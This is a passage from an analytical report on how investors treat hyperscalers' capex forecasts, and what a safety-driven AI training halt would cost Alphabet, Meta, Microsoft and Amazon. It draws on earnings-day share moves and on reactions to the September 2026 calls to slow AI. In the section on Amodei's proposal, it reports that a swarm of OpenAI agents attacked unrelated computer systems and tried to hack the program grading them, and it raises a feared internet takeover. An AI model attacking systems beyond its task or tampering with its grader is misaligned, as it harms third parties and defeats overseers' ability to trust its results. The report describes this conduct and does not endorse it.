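For example, Meta fell about 7% on 22 October 2026, the day after it published its results, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 1.21%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026). If a is zero and b is 1.2 (values chosen for illustration), the market's decline accounts for about 1.5 points of Meta's fall, and the abnormal return is about −5.5%. The Nasdaq index, which contains more technology companies, fell 2.6% that day, and using it instead with b at 1 gives an abnormal return of −4.4%.

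Companies this large also move the index. Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reports that Alphabet's 12.6% fall on 29 October 2026 pulled the S&P 500 down by 0.3%, although four out of five companies in the index rose. Subtracting the index's fall from Alphabet's would therefore remove a little of the effect of Alphabet's own news.

Earnings days are harder to interpret because companies release sales, profit and guidance within an hour or two of each other. An abnormal return of −10% could mean that weak sales accounted for 9 percentage points of the drop and the capex forecast for 1, or the reverse. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing hundreds of announcements in which sales and forecasts surprised investors by different amounts, but four companies reporting a few times a year provide far too few.

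The surprise also has to be measured against investors' expectations, which may differ from the company's last forecast. If analysts already expect a company to raise its forecast by $10 billion, they learn nothing new when it does.

Even a perfect estimate of the abnormal return would not equal R, because the return also reflects the cash the company saves and the business it may lose. Isolating R would require two similar companies that made the same cut, only one of which had published a forecast beforehand. The hyperscalers' record includes nothing close to such a pair.

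### Eleven announcements

The table gives share-price moves from the close before the results to the close after them, with the S&P 500's move in brackets. "After hours" marks a price from the evening of the results.

| Results published | Capex guidance, $ billion | Share move | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2022, Meta | First forecast for 2023: 34–39 | −24.6% (−0.6%) | Revenue down 4%, profit down by half |
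| 1 February 2023, Meta | 2023 cut from 34–37 to 30–33 | +23.3% (+1.5%) | Revenue above estimates, lower cost forecast, $40 billion share buyback |
| 29 October 2025, Meta | Spending to keep growing | −11% (−1.0%) | Large one-time tax charge |
| 29 April 2026, Alphabet | 2026 raised from 175–185 to 180–190 | Almost +7% after hours | Cloud revenue up 63% |
| 29 April 2026, Meta | 2026 raised from 115–135 to 125–145 | More than −6% after hours | Vague answer about returns on AI |
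| 29 April 2026, Microsoft | 2026 forecast of 190 | Flat after hours | Azure cloud revenue up 40% |
| 29 July 2026, Microsoft | 2026 lowered from 190 to 175 | +9% after hours | Profit and revenue above estimates |
| 21 October 2026, Meta | 2026 raised from 130–145 to 135–145 | About −7% (−1.2%) | $25 billion penalty, negative free cash flow |
| 28 October 2026, Microsoft | 2026 lowered from 175 to 170 | +2.5% to +4% after hours | Azure revenue up 48% |
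| 28 October 2026, Alphabet | 2026 held at 195–205 | −12.6% (−0.3%) | Profit and revenue below estimates |
| 29 October 2026, Amazon | 2026 held at 220 | About −7% after hours | Profit and revenue below estimates |

After-hours prices are a poor substitute for closing prices because far fewer people trade in the evening. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta's shares rose more than 5% after hours on 21 October. They closed about 7% lower the next day. Microsoft gives its capex forecast on the earnings call, which starts after it publishes its results, so an early evening price may not reflect the forecast.

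Weekly share-price changes also reflect other news. Thoelcke reports that over the week to early November, Microsoft fell 4.7% and Amazon gained 8.5%, the opposite direction to their evening moves. Both sets of figures could be right if the shares reversed direction the next morning or had moved before the results. But together they don't show whether investors saw either company's guidance as good or bad.

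### Meta's change of plan in 2022 and 2023

Meta's reversal in the winter of 2022–23 is the closest a hyperscaler has come to abandoning a spending plan. In October 2022 it forecast capex of $34–39 billion for 2023, up from $32–33 billion in 2022, although its revenue was shrinking. It also expected operating expenses to rise by about $12 billion. Its shares fell by almost a quarter the next day.

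Two days before the results, the investment firm Altimeter Capital, a Meta shareholder, had published an open letter urging the company to cut annual capex by at least $5 billion and staff costs by a fifth. In November Meta announced that it would lay off 11,000 employees and lowered the top of its capex range by $2 billion. Its shares rose about 5% on a day when the S&P 500 fell about 2%.

The larger cut came in February 2023, when Meta lowered the range to $30–33 billion. The new midpoint of $31.5 billion was 14% below the October midpoint. Meta had cancelled several data-centre projects, writing off about $1.3 billion, and was switching to a cheaper design that could run both AI and its other computing. Its shares rose 23.3% after the announcement.

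Meta saved about $5 billion in 2023 (S in the inequality) and paid about $1.3 billion to get out of unfinished projects (C). If its reputation with investors also suffered, better news hid the effect completely. Investors do not seem to have held the cut against Meta afterwards, either. Its shares nearly tripled in 2023, even though it spent only about $28 billion that year, which was below even its reduced range.

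The capex cut alone cannot explain why Meta's market value rose by roughly $90 billion in a day, many times what the company would save in 2023. Investors might have concluded that Meta would spend less every year from then on. Meta had just lowered its forecasts for capex and operating expenses by a combined $9 billion, and saving that much every year forever is worth about $112 billion at an 8% discount rate. But investors were also reacting to better advertising sales and a $40 billion buyback, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

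Meta's case is strong evidence that investors don't always punish a company for abandoning a capex forecast. It is weaker evidence about how they would react if a company halted AI scaling, because Meta cut spending that its shareholders already disliked, at a time of weak sales, and kept building capacity for AI.

### When higher forecasts had opposite effects

Alphabet and Meta both raised their forecasts on 29 April 2026, and their shares moved in opposite directions that evening. Alphabet had more evidence that customers would pay for the capacity. Its cloud backlog had nearly doubled in a quarter to $462 billion, and Ashkenazi expected just over half of it to become revenue within two years. Gerut reports that when an analyst asked Zuckerberg what signs would show that Meta was on course for a good return, he replied, "That's a very technical question." He said Meta was watching whether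 it could build leading models and products, and would focus on making money from them once they reached a large scale.

The size of the increases may also have mattered, since Alphabet added $5 billion to each end of its range, while Meta added $10 billion. But Microsoft's shares barely moved, even though its forecast that day was at least $35 billion above the average estimate, by far the largest surprise of the three.

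The market had split in a similar way the previous October, when Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all said on the same day that AI spending would keep growing. Sherwood News reported that Alphabet's shares rose sharply, while Microsoft's fell about 3% and Meta's more than 10%. MarketBeat said Meta's drop was its largest after an earnings report in three years and attributed it to the company's capex plans. Meta had also missed profit estimates because of the tax charge, though investors usually give less weight to a one-time charge than to a lasting change in costs.

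Investors apparently judge a capex forecast largely by the revenue they expect from the spending, so they would interpret a cut differently at different companies. At Meta, a cut might remove spending whose returns investors doubted. At Alphabet in April, it would have suggested that the company could not serve customers who had already signed contracts. Alphabet's shares could have fallen a long way, but most of the fall would have counted toward L, the business it loses to rivals, rather than R.

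### Microsoft's lower figures

Microsoft lowered its capital-expenditure forecast twice in 2026, by a total of $20 billion over six months, but it had not decided to build less either time. Its shares rose on the evening of each reduction. The reductions are therefore a weaker test than they first appear of whether guidance commits a company to its spending plans.

The July reduction, from $190 billion to $175 billion, came mostly because Microsoft now assumes that its buildings last longer, so more of its future leases will be classified as operating leases. Suppose Microsoft agrees to rent a data centre for 15 years, and the payments are worth $10 billion today. This would add $10 billion to its capex as a finance lease but nothing as an operating lease, even though the building is the same and the rent may be too.

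The longer lives also raise reported profit. A $15 billion building costs $1 billion a year in depreciation over 15 years but $600 million a year over 25. None of this changes how many chips Microsoft can install or how much cash it spends on them.

SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) suggests that investors were relieved that Microsoft did not increase its spending plans. Alphabet had raised its own spending range by $15 billion that month. Microsoft also earned $4.74 a share, against an estimate of $4.24, and would have beaten the estimate without the roughly 27 cents that came from unusual accounting gains, mostly on its stake in the AI developer Anthropic. Revenue was $2.4 billion higher than expected. Microsoft's shares had lost 19% since the start of the year, so investors may have been ready to welcome any sign that its AI spending was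 paying off.

In October Microsoft cut the forecast by another $5 billion, or about 3%, because other companies had delivered capacity late. Its suppliers' results make this explanation easier to believe. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) notes that IREN, which rents AI computing capacity to customers including Microsoft, had moved a revenue target of more than $4 billion a year into 2027.

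The delay was worth very little to Microsoft's shareholders. If money costs the company 8% a year, postponing $5 billion of spending by six months saves about $200 million. Microsoft was worth roughly $3.8 trillion at its early November share price, so even a 2.5% gain would have added about $94 billion. Nearly all of that gain must have come from other news. Azure had grown faster than analysts expected, and Herrera reports that Hood expected free cash flow to stay positive for the whole fiscal year. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) also emphasised the "big cash flow beat" and the contrast with rivals that were raising more money from investors.

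Commentators nevertheless said investors had rewarded Microsoft's restraint after the October cut. According to Thoelcke, the television host Jim Cramer said Microsoft had the best reaction of the hyperscalers because it was the only one to scale back its capex plans. He conceded that the shares "didn't go up, of course", but said they fell the least. Lebenthal, who favoured heavy spending, called the decrease "very slight" and "basically based on supply chain". Amazon's gain that week also fits badly with Cramer's account, since Amazon had held its forecast at $220 billion and had negative free cash flow.

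When some leases left Microsoft's total, investors welcomed a lower figure that came with a clear explanation and did not insist that the company buy more chips to reach $190 billion. Their response is consistent with guidance being a forecast, but it doesn't show how they would respond if Microsoft left buildings empty while customers were waiting for them.

### October 2026: a bad quarter with an unchanged forecast

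Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, the largest fall in the 2026 record, though the company had not changed its capex guidance for the year. The shares lost about $500 billion in value, the second-largest one-day loss for any company, according to Morningstar's *Tech Down as Alphabet Slides* (2026).

Alphabet had missed estimates of both profit and revenue for the first time in almost four years. Slower growth in search advertising outweighed everything else in the results, Wedbush analyst Ygal Arounian said in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Alphabet's Rare Double Miss*. Chittum reports that search revenue grew 12%, down from 17% in the previous quarter and below the 15% analysts had expected. The cloud business, which sells much of the new computing capacity, more than doubled its revenue.

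Capex was still part of the bad news. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, when analysts had expected plus $2.7 billion, according to *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026). Thomas Monteiro of Investing.com told Wheatley that AI spending had previously hurt only Alphabet's cash flow but was now starting to reduce its profits, and that the pressure would grow as depreciation rose. Wheatley also reports a plan to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. Alphabet itself said only that capex would "increase significantly", so investors may have been reacting to different ideas of its plans.

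Alphabet spent $3.7 billion less on capex in the quarter than analysts had expected. Microsoft also spent less than expected, but its shares rose that evening while Alphabet's fell. These two cases give little support to the idea that investors punish companies for missing capex estimates as they do for missing profit estimates.

After its share price falls 12.6%, a company must sell about 14% more shares to raise the same amount, so Alphabet's managers have good reason to fear disappointing investors. But investors' disappointment in October was mainly about search. A halt to AI development that weakened search or cloud sales could cause a similar fall even at a company that had never forecast its capex.

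Meta's fall a week earlier is also hard to attribute to guidance. Gerut reports that analysts had expected Meta to spend about $140 billion in 2026. That is the midpoint of its new range of $135–145 billion, so raising the bottom by $5 billion should have surprised few of them. Hours before the results, a judge had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over its handling of users' data. Meta also reported a $10 billion charge for a settlement over young people's safety, negative free cash flow of $2.1 billion and a plan for a new class of shares.

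Some suppliers' shares fell further than Meta's. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, lost 10.6% as Meta's spending outlook raised worries about how the industry would pay for AI, according to Xinhua. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, lost more than 10%. These shares fell on a day when a hyperscaler confirmed that it would spend heavily, even though, on the binding view, the suppliers' shareholders are relying on hyperscalers to keep spending. Presumably, investors had begun to doubt that customers could keep financing their orders.

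Tesla, which is not one of the four companies, fell just over 3% on the same day as Meta after cutting its 2026 capex forecast to about $20 billion. Its profit had beaten estimates, but its revenue was flat. The Nasdaq fell 2.6% that day, so the wider market's decline could explain most of Tesla's.

### Oracle's limit on fundraising

Oracle capped its AI fundraising in late October, "to investors' delight", according to *‘Pulling Out All the Stops’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Shareholders had reason to want a limit. Thoelcke reports that Oracle's free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion, its interest expense had risen 55% to $1.4 billion, and it had filed to sell more shares and bonds.

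A cap on fundraising does not directly limit capex. Oracle could spend more than it raises if its operations generate more cash, customers pay in advance or a landlord finances the building. It could also raise the full amount and keep building at the same pace. Investors might therefore have welcomed the cap without wanting Oracle to build less.

In a hypothetical example, a company worth $400 billion sells $20 billion of new shares at the market price. Its existing shareholders now own 95.2% of a company worth $420 billion, so their stake is still worth $400 billion. They lose only if the company spends the new money on something worth less than $20 billion. If they expect each dollar spent to create only 80 cents of value, the sale costs them about $3.8 billion, and they would welcome a promise to sell no more shares. When shareholders welcome a cap on fundraising, their reaction suggests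 that they doubt the returns on further spending or fear that the company will sell shares too cheaply.

Investors' delight either faded or did not outweigh their other worries. Oracle's shares fell 6.3% over the week to early November and were down 39.1% for the year.

### Evidence from larger samples

Economists have studied capex announcements by many more companies, although nearly all were much smaller than a hyperscaler. John McConnell and Chris Muscarella's *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1985) examined more than 600 announcements by US companies between 1975 and 1981. Shares in industrial companies that announced higher budgets rose about 1.3% over two days, after adjustment for the market, and shares in those that announced lower budgets fell about 1.75%. Utilities' shares showed no clear effect, which makes sense if regulators let utilities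 earn little more than their cost of capital.

Oil companies were an exception. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Michael Jensen, 1986) reports that McConnell and Muscarella found that oil companies' shares fell after they increased exploration budgets and rose after they cut them. Jensen argued that the industry had more cash than good projects, and that managers were spending the excess on drilling when they should have returned it to shareholders. Meta's investors seem to have taken a similar view of its spending in 2022.

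A 1.75% loss would take roughly $61 billion off the value of Alphabet, which was worth about $3.5 trillion after its October fall. That figure would be a poor estimate of R, because most of the average loss in the 1985 sample probably reflected the profitable projects that companies were giving up, or the weak demand that led them to cut. A construction halt would also be far more drastic than an ordinary budget cut, so the total fall could be many times larger.

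*Capital Investments and Stock Returns* (2004), by Sheridan Titman, John Wei and Feixue Xie, examines what happens after the announcement. It compares each US company's capex, as a share of sales, with the company's average over the previous three years. Between 1973 and 1996, stocks of companies with the largest increases went on to return about two percentage points a year less than stocks of companies with the largest decreases, after adjustment for size and other characteristics. The gap was wider among companies with high cash flow and little debt, whose managers had more freedom to overspend. It disappeared in the later 1980s, when hostile takeovers gave managers more reason to avoid wasting money.

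These two results suggest that investors may be too pleased with higher budgets at first and later find that the spending earned less than they had hoped. If so, the share price on the day of a cut would make the cut look worse than it was. Hyperscalers are spending unusually large shares of their revenue on capex (about 40% at Alphabet in the third quarter of 2026), but their growing debts make them less like the companies where the effect was strongest. Alphabet's long-term debt, for example, rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year.

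A company that stopped scaling AI for safety reasons might have to withdraw its capital-expenditure forecast altogether. The nearest research concerns earnings guidance. Shuping Chen, Dawn Matsumoto and Shiva Rajgopal's *Is Silence Golden?* (2011) studied US companies that stopped forecasting their quarterly earnings between 2000 and 2006. Shares fell on average in the three days around a public announcement that guidance would end, and analysts' estimates later became less accurate and varied more. But the companies that stopped giving guidance had been performing worse than those that continued, so investors may have taken the announcement as a sign that more bad news was coming.

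Hundreds of companies withdrew their guidance in the spring of 2020 because the pandemic had made their results too hard to predict. Everybody could see the reason, so a withdrawal was much weaker evidence about a company's managers than it would ordinarily be. It is hard to use share prices from that period to measure how investors reacted to the withdrawals, because the companies with most reason to withdraw, such as airlines and hotels, were also losing most of their customers. If one hyperscaler withdrew its capex forecast after a private safety test, investors would have to decide whether to believe its explanation. If several hyperscalers did so after an incident that everyone had seen, they would be closer to the position of companies in 2020.

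### From a small cut to a halt

None of the cuts in this record was an abrupt halt for safety. The largest, Meta's, was 14% over three months, whereas the earlier estimate for Alphabet implies that a construction halt on 1 January 2027 would reduce its capex for the year by 38%, even if it honoured every order. The market's response to Microsoft's 3% cut can't simply be scaled up to predict its response to a halt, because a delay of a few billion dollars leaves analysts' view of 2028 almost unchanged, while a halt might force them to discard it.

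The companies also chose when to cut, and managers are more likely to announce a reduction when they expect investors to like it. Jayaraman and Wu's finding that managers adjust capex to the market's response is consistent with this. Cuts that investors would have punished may therefore be missing from the record because managers never made them. A safety finding could give a company reason to cut when doing so would hurt its share price most, as it would have at Alphabet in April 2026.

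The absence of a visible penalty doesn't rule out a fairly large one. Shares in companies of this size often move by 1% in a day for no obvious reason, and 1% of Alphabet is about $35 billion. A reputational cost of $20 billion would be very hard to detect after an earnings call, but it could still decide whether the company halted if the other terms in the inequality were nearly balanced. The market's moves on 14 September 2026, after calls to slow AI development, are easier to interpret in one respect, because none of the four companies reported results that day.

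The record gives good reason to reject the strongest version of the binding view, in which any retreat from a published capex figure seriously harms the company. R looks small for a modest cut with a commercial explanation, and investors who already think the spending excessive may welcome the cut. The record gives no usable estimate of R for a sudden halt while customers are waiting for capacity, though it does suggest that managers would have more to fear from lost sales and profit than from the lower capex figure itself.

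## Whether stopping AI training would mean missing the forecast

A company could stop all AI training and still spend every dollar of its capex forecast, because a server adds the same amount to capex whether it trains a new model, answers users' questions or sits idle. Whether the company would still want to spend that much depends on how much capacity it had set aside for training and whether anyone else wants to use that capacity.

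Only a construction halt would necessarily reduce capex, and orders already placed would delay the reduction. During a release halt, the company could keep buying chips as long as its researchers could use the ones planned for new products. Sticking to the forecast might then speed up research on unreleased models, even though the halt was meant as a safety measure. During a training halt, the company would have to find another use for its training capacity or buy less of it.

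### How the companies divide their capacity

None of the four hyperscalers publishes how much of its capacity goes to training and how much to inference (running a finished model). Alphabet discloses the most. Ashkenazi said in March that about half of Alphabet's 2026 machine-learning capacity, or slightly more, would go to Google Cloud, according to *Anat Ashkenazi Morgan Stanley Transcript 03 03 26* (2026). That share includes chips that outside customers rent and most of the capacity that runs Google's Gemini models for businesses.

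For the rest, outsiders have to rely on estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks computing capacity, puts Google DeepMind's share of Google's working AI capacity at 46% at the end of 2025, with a range of 32% to 67%. That share includes running Gemini for users. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that training and research alone may take about a quarter of Google's AI capacity, but it also cites an estimate of about 40% from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

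More is known about the AI developers that rent their chips. OpenAI split its computing capacity about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training that year and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports.

| Company | Training and research | Other uses |
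|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 25–40% (outside estimates) | About half for Google Cloud; the rest for its own products |
| Meta | Undisclosed; its AI laboratory has about 52%, including inference | Mostly recommending posts and advertisements |
| Microsoft | Undisclosed | Copilot assistants and Azure customers, in undisclosed shares |
| Amazon | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | About 50% | About 50%, for inference |
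| Anthropic | About 60% of computing costs | About 40%, for inference |

Halting only the large runs that produce new models would free much less capacity than these shares suggest. Epoch AI finds that final training runs used a minority of research computing at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, while experiments and other research used the rest. If that was still true of OpenAI in 2025, its final runs used less than a quarter of its total capacity.

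Training's share of spending also seems to be shrinking across the industry. The analyst firm Futurum (2026) estimates that training fell from 73.9% of spending on AI-platform infrastructure in 2022 to 41.4% in 2025, and projects that it will fall to 28.3% in 2030. If that is right, halting training would leave a declining share of annual capex without its intended use.

Microsoft has said how it prioritizes new chips, but not what share goes to each use. On the January 2026 call, Hood said that new chips went first to Microsoft's Copilot products, then to research and development, and that Azure customers got the rest. SiliconANGLE reported that Nadella said on the July call that giving research teams more chips for training left fewer for cloud customers. Microsoft's transcript of that call contains no such remark, so the wording may be the reporter's, but Hood had described much the same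 trade-off in January.

Alphabet's practice of serving DeepMind first can also limit Google Cloud's near-term sales, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), which reports an October interview with Pichai. Both companies are therefore giving up some cloud revenue to train models, and they could collect it if they stopped training.

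### A $200 billion forecast without training

Suppose a company forecasts capex of $200 billion and plans to use $50 billion worth of the new capacity for training and $150 billion worth for cloud customers and its own products. Those customers and products would use $220 billion worth if it were available, so $70 billion of demand is unmet. Suppose also that all the spending goes on AI capacity, any chip suits any use, and the company can cancel orders it no longer needs. The company stops training on 1 January.

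If demand holds up, waiting customers take the $50 billion of capacity and the company spends $200 billion, as forecast. It still has $20 billion of demand it cannot meet. If customers pay 30 cents a year for each dollar of capacity, the company earns an extra $15 billion a year, which offsets some of the business it may later lose to rivals with newer models.

But customers may want less capacity if the models stop improving. For example, a bank that had planned to give more work to next year's model might postpone the project. If demand falls by a fraction f, the company's capex in billions of dollars is the smaller of 200 and 220 × (1 − f).

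| Fall in demand | Capacity users want, $ billion | Capex, $ billion | Shortfall against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 200 | None |
| 5% | 209 | 200 | None |
| 20% | 176 | 176 | 12% |
| 40% | 132 | 132 | 34% |

The company would miss its forecast only if demand fell by more than about 9%. A 20% fall would produce a shortfall slightly smaller than Meta's 14% cut in the winter of 2022–23. A 40% fall would require a 34% cut, close to the largest Alphabet could make in 2027 if it honoured every order.

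The answer depends heavily on how much unmet demand the company had. If users had wanted only $180 billion of capacity, the company would have had $20 billion too much even if demand had not fallen. Hood described the shortage in July as "relatively extreme" but did not give its size. She said that when Microsoft's engineers got more capacity out of existing equipment, the company sold it within the quarter.

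Rental prices also suggest a substantial queue for AI chips. Renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reported that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year.

In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. The deal shows that a developer can quickly find a paying customer for a data centre built for its own use, although xAI was not halting training for safety and was expanding Colossus 2 at the same time.

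It also shows that the waiting customers are likely to be AI developers. If they took all $50 billion of capacity in the example and used half for research, $25 billion worth would still go towards new models, which would lower B just as handing over chips and buildings would.

Any fall in demand would probably take time to reduce capex. Hood said in January that Microsoft's largest customers had contracted for some of its AI chips for the chips' entire useful life, and those customers would owe the money whether or not Microsoft kept training. Spending in later years is more at risk. Pichai said Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead, so a training halt in early 2027 could put orders for 2029 in doubt while capex for 2027 was still on target.

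### What investors think the money is for

Investors could object that they tolerate negative free cash flow from building data centres only because they expect better models to bring in new revenue. A training halt would end that expectation even if the company spent the full amount it had forecast.

Managers have encouraged investors to think this way. Ashkenazi told analysts in February that most of Alphabet's capex would go to computing for DeepMind and to meeting cloud customers' demand, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Nadella said in October 2025 that Microsoft had to fund its own research and models "because in the long run that's what's going to differentiate us", according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*.

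Suppose, using invented numbers, that investors expect each dollar of a company's $200 billion capex budget to create $1.20 of value if models keep improving and 90 cents if they don't. A training halt turns an expected gain of $40 billion into an expected loss of $20 billion. The company's market value falls by $60 billion, even though its capex is on target.

Shareholders would then want the company to miss its forecast, because each further dollar of capex would lose them ten cents. A company that kept building to protect its reputation would be wasting their money. If this objection is correct, a training halt could be expensive, but investors would have less reason to hold the company to its capex figure afterwards.

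Most of the $60 billion also belongs in L rather than R, because investors would have expected revenue from better models even without a capex forecast. But Alphabet has more to explain than Amazon, because it has tied its spending to DeepMind fairly explicitly. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon told investors in October that most of its 2026 capex was for AWS.

There is also some evidence that investors judge the spending by cloud revenue. On Microsoft's January call, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley said the shares were down after hours and suggested that capex was growing faster than investors expected and Azure perhaps more slowly. Hood replied that Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. A training halt that moved chips to Azure would, at least for a while, have raised the Azure growth rate that investors were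 worried about.

How much a halt would disappoint investors depends partly on whether other developers keep training. Microsoft's cloud offers more than 11,000 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and Nadella said in July that customers could swap one for another. If Microsoft alone stopped training, they could run other developers' newer models on the same chips, but if every developer stopped, demand for chips might grow more slowly across the industry.

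### Meta and the cloud companies

Meta would find it harder to reuse its training capacity because it has little cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, had about 52% of the company's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, with a range of 33% to 81%. If half of Meta's roughly $140 billion of capex went to the laboratory, and the laboratory used half of that for training and research, Meta would need another use for $35 billion of new capacity. Both shares are rough assumptions, and some of Meta's capex has nothing to do with AI.

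Meta's systems for choosing posts and advertisements could use some of the capacity that training would have used. They already use most of the capacity outside the laboratory, and SemiAnalysis thinks Meta would still earn attractive returns by making them larger. Meta could also serve more users with its AI model, Muse. But the company told investors in October that Muse was "very compute-intensive to run" and would become profitable only as its running costs fell and its revenue grew. Serving more Muse users would keep the chips in use but, for now, would probably increase Meta's losses on Muse.

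Meta could rent chips to other companies too. Epoch AI says Meta may begin selling capacity in 2026, and xAI's deal suggests that a developer needs only one large customer to fill a data centre. Meta also rents capacity from others, and its publicly reported deals from 2025 with CoreWeave, Google, Nebius and Oracle come to perhaps $7–8 billion a year. It could move the work it runs there onto its own chips and keep its capex on target, but it would save little if it still had to pay for the rented capacity.

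The three cloud companies all have customers waiting, but they would be stopping different amounts of training. Alphabet has a large laboratory and a cloud business short of chips. Pichai told analysts in April, "We are compute constrained in the near term," according to SiliconANGLE (2026). AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in third-quarter capex. Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale of Amazon's or Microsoft's frontier work, so outsiders cannot tell how much capacity either would have to reassign.

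Of the four companies, Meta would be the most likely to make a visible cut in capex if it stopped training AI. But its investors have been the most sceptical of AI spending, and they welcomed a cut in 2023. Alphabet could more easily meet its forecast after a halt, but it might lose more of the growth that investors expect from its models.

### When a hyperscaler's customer stops training

The company that stops training may not be the one that forecast the capital spending. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic stopped training, Amazon and Google would have to decide what to do with their construction plans.

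If AI training stopped, companies might not need to change their capital-expenditure forecasts at first. Anthropic could use its training chips to serve customers and keep paying the same rent. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so there would probably be plenty of customer demand for those chips.

Stopping training could make a developer better able to pay its bills. In late 2025, Anthropic projected an operating loss of $5.2 billion for the year, before items such as depreciation. Without the $4.1 billion it spent on training, the loss would have been $1.1 billion. This assumes that Anthropic could have avoided all its training costs and kept all its revenue. Keeping that revenue would become less likely the longer its rivals went on improving their models.

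If OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training and gave up the chips they used for it, the market could absorb them. Applying the companies' 2025 training shares to Epoch AI's estimates of their capacity puts the amount at about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, or 10% of the roughly 16 million operating worldwide at the end of that year. Global capacity tripled in 2025, and at that rate the industry would add that much in about a month.

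Their future orders matter much more. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and has forecast internally that it will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If it stopped training and needed only half the increase, hyperscalers would have to find other customers for several gigawatts or build less. They could meet their 2026 forecasts but still have to revise down what they have said about 2027.

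Amazon could have particular trouble replacing Anthropic as a customer. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic used around 58% of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, assuming those chips accounted for half of Anthropic's power capacity. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium, and companies that wrote their software for Nvidia chips might need time to adapt it.

Microsoft's exposure to OpenAI also seems to be growing. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), an AI-assisted article on a German news site, puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $10 billion for July to September. If that is right, OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue rose from 7% in the previous fiscal year to about 11%, based on the $92.3 billion of quarterly revenue reported in Wheatley's *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (2026). Nadella said in October 2025 that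 Microsoft was willing to refuse business that was too concentrated, which would make it easier to reuse its data centres if one customer left.

If a hyperscaler cut its forecast because a customer had stopped training, it would be responding to lower demand, as Hood has said Microsoft would, so R should be small. The hyperscaler could also avoid the cut by giving the spare chips to its own researchers. If Anthropic gave up some of Google's chips, for example, DeepMind would have first claim on them, and Google could meet its capex forecast by training more models itself.

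## How markets took the calls to slow AI in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the hyperscalers' main AI customers, called for slower progress in AI. Investors had until Monday morning to consider what this meant for the companies that build data centres. No halt took place, but investors' response is the closest thing so far to a test of how they would treat one made for safety reasons.

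### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing AI. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

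Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this at once, whatever its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limit how fast AI could advance without checks. Amodei said some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

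Amodei's plan would mostly make developers take longer over testing and safeguards before moving on to a more capable model. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". None of his three steps mentions data centres or capex, so a hyperscaler could follow them and still buy every chip it had planned to buy.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk backed Amodei the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). On Monday Altman added that slowing down meant keeping the growth of models' abilities in step with work on safety and monitoring, not stopping (罗, 2026, *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车”*).

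None of these three men runs one of the four hyperscalers, so investors in Alphabet or Microsoft were reacting to what other companies might do, and to the chance that their own company would join in.

### Monday 14 September

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost 5.86%, its largest fall since 1 July, and all 30 of its stocks fell, according to 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮* (2026). Media reports put the loss across the chip supply chain at more than $500 billion.

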